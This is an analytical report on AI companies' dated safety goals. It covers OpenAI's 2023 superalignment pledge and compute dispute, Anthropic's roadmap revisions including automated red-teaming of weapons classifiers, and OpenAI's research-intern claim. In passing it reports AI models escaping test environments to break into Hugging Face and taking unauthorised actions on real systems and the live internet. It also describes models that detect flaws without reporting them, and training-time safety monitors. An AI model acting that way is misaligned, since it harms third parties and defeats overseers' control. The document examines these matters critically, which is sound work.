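This gives 100 times the output at 99 percent automation and 1,000 times at 99.9 percent. The formula holds only if people can trust the automated part without redoing it, and making that trust possible was the problem the team was trying to solve.

OpenAI promised chips more prominently than staff because Leike wanted to "turn compute into alignment". For example, researchers could have a model write many critiques of another model's answer and keep the best one, or have it examine every neuron in another model. Later they could run many copies of the automated researcher. The team had about 20 people at the time, and Leike thought it unlikely to exceed 100 within the four years.

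Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that a system creative enough to do original alignment research might already be dangerous, so anyone who could safely build one might have little left for it to solve. Leike replied that people could give the system small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper. He also argued that judging alignment research is easier than producing it.

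The first reply is weaker than it sounds because, as Filan pointed out, someone choosing the next experiment needs a view of the whole problem. The second reply is plausible in most of science, but alignment experts disagree about which directions are promising, as Leike accepted.

### Why four years, and what would count as success

Leike said the team wanted an ambitious goal that still felt achievable and would be useful even if AI improved very quickly. The team could also realistically plan four years ahead. So the date came much more from a guess about when the solution would be needed than from an estimate of how long the work would take.

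He then worked backwards from mid-2027. The automated researcher should be mostly finished by mid-2026. By mid-2025, the team should know which techniques could align it and have mostly engineering left to do, so they had two years to solve the open research problems.

The schedule also depended on other people building capable enough models. The team had tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on alignment research and found that it wasn't very useful. If models improved slowly, Leike said, the project might take longer "for the best reasons", because the danger would also be further away. This reasoning is sensible, but a company could also use it as an excuse for missing the date.

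If the team fell short for other reasons, Leike said, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". He also said that an audit of the team's success must be independent of the company, but the announcement named no auditor.

Leike worried more about experts disagreeing over whether a model was safe than about a model that everyone could see was unsafe. He imagined a company delaying a model worth a billion dollars a week while its alignment staff kept reporting inconclusive results. To avoid this, he wanted better ways to measure alignment.

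One measure he described compares what a model can detect with what it reports. Researchers take a good answer, such as a piece of code, and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train a model to tell the two versions apart, then ask it to critique the flawed one. If it detects 90 percent of the flaws but mentions only 60 percent in its critiques, the 30-point gap suggests that it can recognise many problems it doesn't report.

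A team could set a dated target for shrinking that gap, and an outsider could check the result. The gap would still be only a partial measure because, as Filan pointed out, training might produce a model that spots what looks wrong to people, which can differ from what is wrong.

### Ten months

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, that the team released a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stands in for people, who will be less capable than the systems they supervise, but its mistakes may differ from a person's.

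By then the team had lost much of Sutskever's help. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never came back to work and did not help direct the team after Thanksgiving.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. (Rosie Campbell, a former employee, later testified that she was told at the end of 2024 that the team would be disbanded, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Kahn's account was published in May and is probably the better guide to the date.)

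Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described the company's approach from then on, which put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for aligning future ones. In effect, the company was prioritizing a different problem from the one in the 2023 goal.

### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that the company never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, or 5 percent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for the first three years, with the bulk in the fourth. (That "1 or 2 percent" is a possible schedule, not a measurement of what the team received.)

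Many outsiders took the promise to be larger than any of these. The South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the project would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. But the announcement covered only compute "secured to date", meaning what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

The difference matters because AI companies' computing power grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and the total tripled every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700. The table shows the share of each year's compute that alignment would receive.

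| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's total, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 5% of the first year's total, every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1% of the first year's total for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

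The tripling is invented, but any fast growth gives a similar pattern. The most generous reading gives alignment 40 times as much compute as the least generous. Even with a fixed block of 20 units a year, alignment would receive less than 1 percent of the company's compute in the year the goal is due.

Growth also means that OpenAI would give up a smaller share of its compute by waiting. Handing over 20 units would take a fifth of its compute in the first year, but only 0.7 percent in the fourth. But Leike's plan required answers to the main research questions within two years, and by then the team would have received only 2 of its 20 units on the schedule in the third row.

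The starting total is also uncertain. Leike told AXRP that "secured" included compute OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and only OpenAI knows how much that was. If those orders came to another 100 units a year, a 20 percent block would be 40 units, which is 13.3 percent of the second year's total and 1.5 percent of the fourth's.

When Filan asked why the figure was 20 percent, Leike said it had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger share would have made people doubt that OpenAI could still build leading models. He did not know how much compute the team would need, and thought it might be much less or much more. So the figure was chosen largely as a signal and may have been a poor estimate of what the research required.

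### Did the compute arrive?

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, the team could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, but leaders routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

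McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that the company had never used it. The provision may still have kept other people from speaking, including some who could have confirmed or corrected the story.

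The sources' main claim, that the team received nowhere close to 20 percent, is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it seems. If the pledge meant 5 percent a year, a team receiving its full share would have had only about 4 percent after ten months. If the pledge left most of the compute for the fourth year, OpenAI could not yet have broken it in May 2024.

The refused requests are better evidence of whether OpenAI meant to deliver the compute. Leike had said in 2023 that the team still had to learn how to spend so much compute wisely, which would justify a slow start. By 2024 its researchers had experiments they wanted to run, and one source said that the lack of compute held back their more ambitious ideas. If OpenAI meant to keep its pledge, it could easily have given them some of the compute then. But chips were scarce, and leaders may have refused other teams just as often. We would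 need those teams' figures to know whether the alignment researchers were refused more often.

Five sources said that the trouble got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, but a sixth said that it had been there from the start. Both could be true. The five accounts suggest that the team may have suffered mainly because it lost a powerful leader. If the sixth is right, however, OpenAI was already failing to support its public promise before any falling-out.

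### The promise in 2023 and in 2024

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it still upheld the commitment and that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman said the same on X.

| | Announcement, July 2023 | Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's reply, 2024 |
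|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 20% | 20% | At least 20% |
| Of what | Compute secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's computing resources | Computing resources secured by July 2023 |
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligence | Research on AI safety | AI safety |
| Who does the work | The new team, with help from many others | Not stated | Teams across the company |
| Period | Four years | Not stated | "A multi-year period" |

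OpenAI is right that the pledge was not for the Superalignment team alone. The 2023 text said that many teams would contribute, and Leike told AXRP that the compute was for "this effort", which he then rephrased as the effort of aligning superintelligence. Kahn's sources describe what one team received, so OpenAI could in principle have given the rest to alignment work by other teams.

OpenAI's claim that the pledge always covered AI safety in general has much less support. In the announcement, the company dedicated the compute to one problem, superintelligence alignment, and treated the safety of current models as separate work. The senators had already blurred this distinction in their question, which made it easier for OpenAI to answer broadly.

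The broader wording makes the pledge far easier to keep. Leike said in 2023 that the work of aligning current models had moved to other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, and that this work makes the models more commercially valuable. If OpenAI counted this work toward the pledge, it could meet a safety commitment largely by improving its own products. "A multi-year period" also removes the end date, so the company has no deadline for showing that it delivered.

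### Looking for an accounting

OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has given to alignment, or to safety in general, since it made the pledge. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in 2026, was unlikely to reveal these figures. Musk claimed that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission, and the judge told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

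Some testimony did come close to the subject. Campbell, who had worked on another of OpenAI's safety teams, testified that the company's mission would be difficult to achieve without those teams' work. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI also needed computing power for commercial products. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal.

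A different 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026. OpenAI had been testing models for offensive hacking skills when the models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some training, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards. One was a system that monitors models during training and testing and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity.

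OpenAI's safety monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run the models, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That share varies widely between jobs, according to Liu (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

This 20 percent is a share of the compute used by the monitored work, not of OpenAI's total. If that work used a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring it would take another 2 percent. Monitoring is also an ongoing use of compute to keep current models under control, whereas the 2023 pledge was for solving a research problem.

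OpenAI could still try to count monitoring towards the pledge as the company described it in 2024. In the example where compute triples every year, 2 percent of the fourth year's total is 54 units, more than twice the 20 units OpenAI would owe over all four years on the least generous readings. OpenAI could therefore claim to have kept its promise by running a system it needed anyway, without spending any of that compute on new alignment research.

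OpenAI should be able to estimate how much compute it has used for alignment since July 2023, because it clearly keeps detailed records of how it allocates its chips. In September 2026 it published a chart of how it had moved chips between models after finding that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In a single week the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI might have trouble deciding which projects count as alignment, but it could publish the list and let readers judge.

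### What the date did

The goal doesn't seem to have made the team much bigger. Leike said in 2023 that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire. He expected the team to grow from about 20 people to perhaps 30 by the end of the year, but it had about 25 when OpenAI disbanded it, though it may have hired more and lost some. OpenAI had also appealed to machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, and the announcement may have attracted good ones. If so, it would be hard to tell whether they came because of the date, the promised compute or the chance to work with Sutskever.

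The date probably didn't determine the team's choice of problem either. Training AI systems to do alignment research was already one of the three parts of OpenAI's earlier alignment work. The deadline may have made the team more willing to depend on that idea, because with only four years it is tempting to leave the hardest part to an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Leike's milestones set the order of the work.

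The pledge's main benefit to the team should have been bargaining power. Leike took it as an assurance that the compute would be available, and he was optimistic about getting more if the team could use it well. But the team had to compete for chips every quarter, and Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win those arguments. This suggests that his influence helped the team more inside the company than the public pledge did.

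The four-year period may even have weakened the team's position, because a manager who refused a request for compute in early 2024 could say that OpenAI had until 2027 to deliver it. If OpenAI had promised a fixed number of chips each quarter, the team could have shown within months that the company was falling behind. The researchers could also have planned around the chips, which would have given them the slack that stretch goals need.

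The pledge was more useful to outsiders. Because OpenAI had publicly promised 20 percent, journalists could ask whether it had delivered, and senators could demand an answer. Without a number, a few researchers' complaints about a shortage of chips would have been an ordinary internal dispute.

### The goal in late 2026

On Leike's schedule, OpenAI should have mostly finished its automated alignment researcher by mid-2026. The company has since set other target dates, including one for an intern-level research assistant, but those are for automating AI research in general.

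OpenAI could hardly blame slow progress in AI if it missed its four-year alignment goal. In September, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that reasoning models can now collaborate with people and carry out research projects. He says the first results that gave him confidence in such models came in mid-2023, about when OpenAI announced the goal. He still describes AI as an intellect we do not fully understand, and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

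The same month, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks earlier. To meet the 2023 goal, OpenAI would have to convince safety researchers by July 2027 that it can align systems much smarter than people. That will be difficult after its own models attacked another company during testing, although one failure in a hacking test doesn't prove that the long-term research has gone badly.

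OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it still holds to the goal. Leike, who promised that the team would tell the public if it fell short, left for Anthropic in 2024, and Sutskever has also left. Altman ran the company when it set the deadline, so he is the obvious person to report the result.

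## Anthropic's dated safety goals and their revisions

Anthropic, which Leike joined after leaving OpenAI, sets more modest dated goals. Most goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap cover one piece of work, such as a report or a prototype, and were due within a year. The company publicly logs every change. By October 2026 it had logged several successes and one delay, and had retired the roadmap's only alignment goal.

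### From commitments to public goals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards if its models reached certain capabilities. Anthropic defined the safeguards for its next models in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined, intending to specify them later.

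Anthropic reviewed this approach in February 2026 and concluded that the commitments had pushed its staff to develop stronger safeguards, including better classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first version.

Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found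 that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept its commitments by defining the unspecified safeguards as ones that were easy to provide, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it dropped its unconditional promise of adequate safeguards and introduced the roadmap. In the new policy, Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public goals that it will grade openly, "not hard commitments". The policy does require Anthropic to maintain a roadmap and report on it.

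Anthropic intends the dates mainly as a "forcing function" for its own staff. Safety work can require help, and sometimes sacrifices, from several departments and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. An engineer who needs a month of another team's time has a better case if the company has published a deadline.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about which models it would release. The company promises to make a good argument for its decisions, but it also decides what counts as a good argument. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The group thinks honesty about a company's constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice. But 11 other companies have adopted similar policies, and GovAI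 worries that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

GovAI's argument is a good reason to drop a promise that a company expects to break. But it doesn't answer thezvi's objection, because the roadmap would let Anthropic release its next model even if it had missed every date.

### Eight months of changes

The table covers the goals that Anthropic set between February and April 2026, and what had happened to them by 19 October.

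| Goal | Original date | Change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Logged as complete on 2 April | It had chosen and begun two projects |
| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no dated goal to follow it | Other internal processes would drive the work |
| Moonshot: plan for extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | Resources went to the general security goal |
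| Moonshot: verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, and renamed | The old name suggested too narrow an approach |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Logged as complete on 8 July | Its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July, retired on 19 October | It wanted to reflect on which alignment goals are most effective |
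| Automate red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Its system passed the test |
| Make general security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 October | It is building more data centres |
| Automate attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None | |
| Keep central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | |

As of 24 November, Anthropic's log had 12 entries, the latest five dated 19 October. Anthropic added none between 29 July and 19 October, so it did not record what had happened to the alignment goal until 18 days after the goal was due.

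Anthropic also stated how confident it was in many of the goals when it set them, whereas OpenAI gave no comparable estimate for its four-year target. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would write the data-retention report and start the moonshots, and it did both. It was only moderately confident about the red-teaming goal and most of the alignment goal, and it achieved one of them early and retired the other. These are too few goals to judge how good its forecasts are.

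### The moonshots

In February, Anthropic planned to answer each moonshot's main open questions within six months. For one project, staff would work out what the company's systems would look like under extreme security, including networks isolated from the outside world, and how much this would slow people down. In the first phase, due on 15 May, they would list the necessary components and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

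Ten days before that date, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It wanted to use the resources for its general security goal, a long list of improvements to existing systems, because it expected that work to bring greater safety benefits. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

The change extended a six-week task to six months, so a preliminary analysis was now due when Anthropic had hoped to have answers. Anthropic still had a respectable reason, because it used the resources for another safety goal and not for a product. But the change suggests that even a wealthy company lacked the resources to pursue both goals at full speed, and that it delayed the more speculative work.

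In October, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project. It had made the inventory, begun using some of the controls, and built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity. It had not focused on physical security controls, "in favor of other work".

The original project description included physical controls, but the dated first phase did not require building them. A strict grader could therefore accept the inventory, ask to see the analysis of costs and timelines, and mark the wider project as incomplete. In *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old wordings, the status is "Completed", and the gap is mentioned only in the update below it. On the same day, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its general security goal, so it may have moved some of this work instead of abandoning it.

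The project seems to have changed Anthropic's mind. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible, but in October it said it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. That is a smaller step than isolating the whole company, but it is the kind of result a learning goal should produce.

The other moonshot was a prototype for checking that an output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such a check could expose an attacker who had secretly altered a model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live systems, and it now signs all model outputs in internal traffic. This has caught one rare, harmless fault.

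Anthropic had called the technique "provable inference" but renamed it "inference verification" when it announced that it had achieved the goal, explaining that it wanted high assurance and could reach it in several ways. The new name implies something weaker than proof, but the explanation is reasonable and the prototype appears to do what the original goal described. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists an article on provable inference, so outsiders have more than the log to examine.

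### Red-teaming finished early

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Hundreds of people had already taken part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's goal was an internal red-teaming method that would match or beat all of them together at getting past the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

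Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with human submissions to bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The company tested the system on the bounties' eight questions against three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 contests. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while people had taken weeks to months. Anthropic met the goal almost three months early.

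The 24 contests aren't independent, because an attack that works on one generation of classifier may work on the next. But even if they amount to only eight independent contests, an evenly matched system would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. So the system was very probably better than the best submissions.

Whether Anthropic met the whole goal is less certain. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. Comparing the system with the best submission also ignores the variety of weaknesses that many people can find. If a hundred people find 20 different weaknesses, the company can repair all 20, but one excellent attack reveals only one weakness. Anthropic judged its own findings to be "more substantial in aggregate", which was the test it had set, and it plans to publish more detail.

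This was still the most convincing success in the log. Anthropic had named the adversary in advance, the adversary was trying to succeed, and a reader can follow the results. Anthropic also had a technical path in mind from the start, so by Kerr's test this was a hard goal rather than a stretch goal.

### A goal that allowed for no successor

Anthropic has agreed not to keep some customers' data. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. In February, Anthropic set a goal of writing an internal report on the problem by 1 April. In its summary of the goal, it said it would then "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the report, but in the details it said that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't doing so.

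Staff finished the report three days early, and on 5 May the company announced that it would not set a new goal. It was working on a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and it thought other internal processes would advance that work without a public date.

Anthropic had therefore done everything the detailed text promised, but not what the summary would lead a reader to expect. Its reason also addresses only one of the roadmap's two purposes. A public date may not make staff work faster if they are already under enough pressure, but it would have told customers and policymakers when to expect the result. Anthropic has left itself a similar way out of its January 2027 goal on the pace of AI development.

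### The retired alignment goal

The roadmap's alignment goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the principles it hopes its models will follow. In May, Anthropic still listed the goal with a due date of 1 October. The goal had four main parts, and Anthropic reported on each when it retired the goal.

| What Anthropic planned | What it reported in October |
|---|---|
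| Keep the public Constitution up to date | It had done so |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution | It did so at first, then stopped doing it routinely |
| Assess models' behaviour with interpretability as well as other methods | It had done so, and all recent system cards included interpretability evidence |
| Thoroughly test its arguments that the models are aligned | It had done so "not as extensively as we had intended" |

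Anthropic stopped the routine checks of training data because they had found nothing its existing reviews had missed. It later repeated the check on another sample and again found nothing. This is mildly reassuring, but the check looked only for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude itself could detect, so it could have missed subtler problems or ones Claude tends to overlook.

Anthropic planned to test its alignment arguments with model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned models like those in OpenAI's 2023 plan. When it set the goal, it said it had run several limited exercises of this kind and would need more to call the testing thorough. It published findings from some tests in its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, but did not explain in the log why it had done less than intended.

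The October 2026 roadmap therefore has dated goals for every area except alignment. It does not include Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability. Anthropic still promises to update the public Constitution and says it will publish more of its thinking about alignment goals.

### Why alignment has no date

A target for alignment is harder to write than one for red-teaming, where Anthropic could compare two lists of jailbreaks. All four parts of the retired goal were activities, so the company could have completed them without its models becoming better aligned. But the goal also included a long-term result. Anthropic wanted the egregious violations of the Constitution that Claude could detect in real use to be rare or to require an explicit jailbreak.

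The company could have turned this into a dated target by defining "rare" numerically. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains such a violation, and the target is to halve that rate within a year. In a sample of a million conversations, the expected number would fall from ten to five, which could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 100 million, it would fall from 1,000 to 500, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The count would exclude violations that Claude can't recognise, and a company could appear to meet the target by using a less sensitive detector. Still, the target would measure behaviour, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the lack of any dated goal.

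Another possibility is that Anthropic had largely finished the work. It reported doing most of what it planned, and could have called this goal "broadly achieved" by the standard it applied to the moonshots. To its credit, it was stricter here. But the company says it will set new goals whenever it achieves old ones, and on the same day it added two policy goals and no alignment goal, so it evidently did not treat this as an ordinary success.

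Events that summer suggest that the goal was poorly chosen, and the company's own explanation is similar. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) discussed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In a fourth, a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

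A team could have completed all four parts of the goal without addressing either of those problems, so it was sensible to look for a better one. It is harder to understand why Anthropic had no replacement, because it had named two specific faults in its models seven weeks before it retired the goal. It could have set a date for halving the rate at which new models take harmful actions in simulations of such incidents, even if some models might notice they were being tested.

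The best explanation is probably that the goal was poorly chosen and only partly completed. The lack of a dated alignment goal matters more if public deadlines force progress as Anthropic hopes. When two departments compete for the same engineers, a public deadline gives one of them an extra argument, and the alignment researchers no longer have such a deadline. But a bad target could pull them towards work that is easy to count, so a few months without a date may do less harm than another list of activities.

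### Did Anthropic keep its own rule?

Anthropic's policy says the company will strive to avoid making goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Version 3.4, issued in July 2026, still included this rule. Most of the log is consistent with it. The company finished the red-teaming early and made the general security goal harder without moving its date.

The moonshot delay also complies, because Anthropic chose to do something else first. But a company with limited staff can describe almost any failure this way, since it could usually have met the date by taking people off other work. The word "simply" makes the rule even looser, because any additional reason is enough to comply. It is hard to imagine an entry clearly breaking the rule unless Anthropic admitted that it had tried and failed.

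The alignment goal comes closest. Anthropic did less testing than it intended, gave no reason, and then removed the goal. It had also made another part of the goal easier to meet in July. The original deadline for publishing a new version of the Constitution was 90 days after a relevant internal update. Under the July wording, the 90 days begin when the company deploys a model trained on the new version. If staff revised the document in January and deployed such a model in June, the deadline would move from April to September. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it gives the company more time. The new wording is still sensible, because a new version matters less to the public until a model trained on it is deployed.

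A company can also make a goal easier by accepting a narrower result. In February, Anthropic promised policy proposals to manage the industry's risks "globally". It counts this goal as met by a framework that it wrote "primarily with the US federal government in mind" (Anthropic, 2026), though it encourages other governments to adapt the framework. The framework could have a global effect because American law would reach several of the leading AI companies, but Anthropic did not mention the narrower focus in its log.

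These discrepancies are fairly small, and people can find them only because Anthropic keeps its old wordings online. The changes are therefore on the record, unlike goal erosion, and that record is better than the ones the American government kept for its Alzheimer's goal and OpenAI has kept for its compute pledge.

### The threshold came before the dates

In the roadmap, Anthropic says AI might be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, by which time it expected to have accomplished most of its goals. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company told investors in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not believe its newest released model had reached the threshold.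 METR, an independent evaluator, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

By the filing date, Anthropic had reported finishing the moonshots, the red-teaming and the policy proposals. It had not yet reported finishing the automated attack investigations or the central records of AI development, both due on 1 January 2027, and it had done only part of the planned alignment work. Whether this amounts to "most" of the goals depends on how one counts them. The central records are an important omission because they are meant partly to catch AI systems that behave badly inside the company, a danger that grows as AI does more of the research.

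On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). No roadmap goal had required it. The pause was probably a greater sacrifice than any step in the log, and it suggests that the company's judgement can matter more than its dated goals. It doesn't fully answer thezvi, since Anthropic is also free to resume releases.

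### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic removes some material from the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. This is reasonable for a list of security weaknesses, but it makes the general security goal hard to check, because success means completing a "strong majority" of the improvements on a list whose items outsiders can't see. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in its Risk Reports and to try to give a brief reason, but it doesn't require this for the roadmap.

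All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can read the complete roadmap, so an employee could notice if the public log was misleading. The policy also says that Anthropic will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's former employees had less protection when they described the shortage of compute. But staff who own shares in a company still have a reason to keep quiet about its failures.

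Even the complete roadmap might not show how many people worked on each goal, or whether all the resources moved off the moonshot in May went to the general security work. Outside reviewers have had different levels of access to internal information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, but kept the right to redact non-public information from the published text.

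Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed. The August 2026 report came too early to cover the October changes. Anthropic will have to say in the next report, due by February 2027, whether it counts the alignment goal as missed.

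## How a company decides that a target has been met

When Anthropic reports on its alignment goal, it will be judging its own work. OpenAI has already done this. On 6 September 2026 it announced, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern by September. To judge an announcement like this, readers need to know who defined success and when, what the company measured, who decided that the result was good enough, and how much of the evidence is public.

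### What counts as a research intern

When Altman set the goal in October 2025, he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. "Intern-level" is vague, because interns' work ranges from tidying spreadsheets to running experiments that end up in a published paper.

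By March 2026 OpenAI had a more precise target, an "autonomous" intern that could do tasks that take a person a few days, as Heaven reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). In September OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

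The length of the tasks was therefore public more than five months before OpenAI graded itself, so the company probably didn't choose it to fit the final results. But the description of the intern had changed from "autonomous" to "under human direction". Both could describe the same system, since even a very independent intern works for somebody, but a tester would mark down an autonomous intern whenever a researcher had to step in, and would expect that with a directed one.

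Neither version has a pass mark, so a system can "carry out" research whether it completes nine in ten of these tasks or three in ten. OpenAI also didn't say how much direction would be too much. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that the company had handled every step itself, from setting the goal to publishing the grade.

### The evidence behind the grade

OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal according to its own measurements, but it did not say which measurement it had used to decide this. The figure that attracted the most attention concerns agents, which are AI systems that work through a task by themselves, for example by writing and running code. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

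The figure of 3.1 workdays measures how long agents run, although Kahn (2026) described it in Fortune as more than three days of research output for each human day (*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Jungco explains in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) that 3.1 eight-hour workdays come to 24.8 hours, and that the count includes agents that other agents start. A researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each reaches 24.8 hours, even if the researcher then deletes all the code the agents write.

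Several of OpenAI's other figures also measure activity. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI noted that they also had much more compute. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, which is a better sign that the agents were useful. One team had stopped holding its help sessions. But an agent that is very good at fixing broken experiments may still be unable to carry out a research task that lasts several days.

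The success rates come closest to testing the definition. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. The company excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. If 50 out of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50 out of 70, or 71 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. Researchers also choose the tasks, and they have little reason to choose ones they expect the agents to fail.

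Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That is at most one working day, and the definition refers to tasks of a few days. A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that agents need help at random moments, at a steady rate, and that half of all eight-hour tasks need none. A three-day task is like three of these in a row, so the chance of completing it without help is

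0.5³ = 0.125

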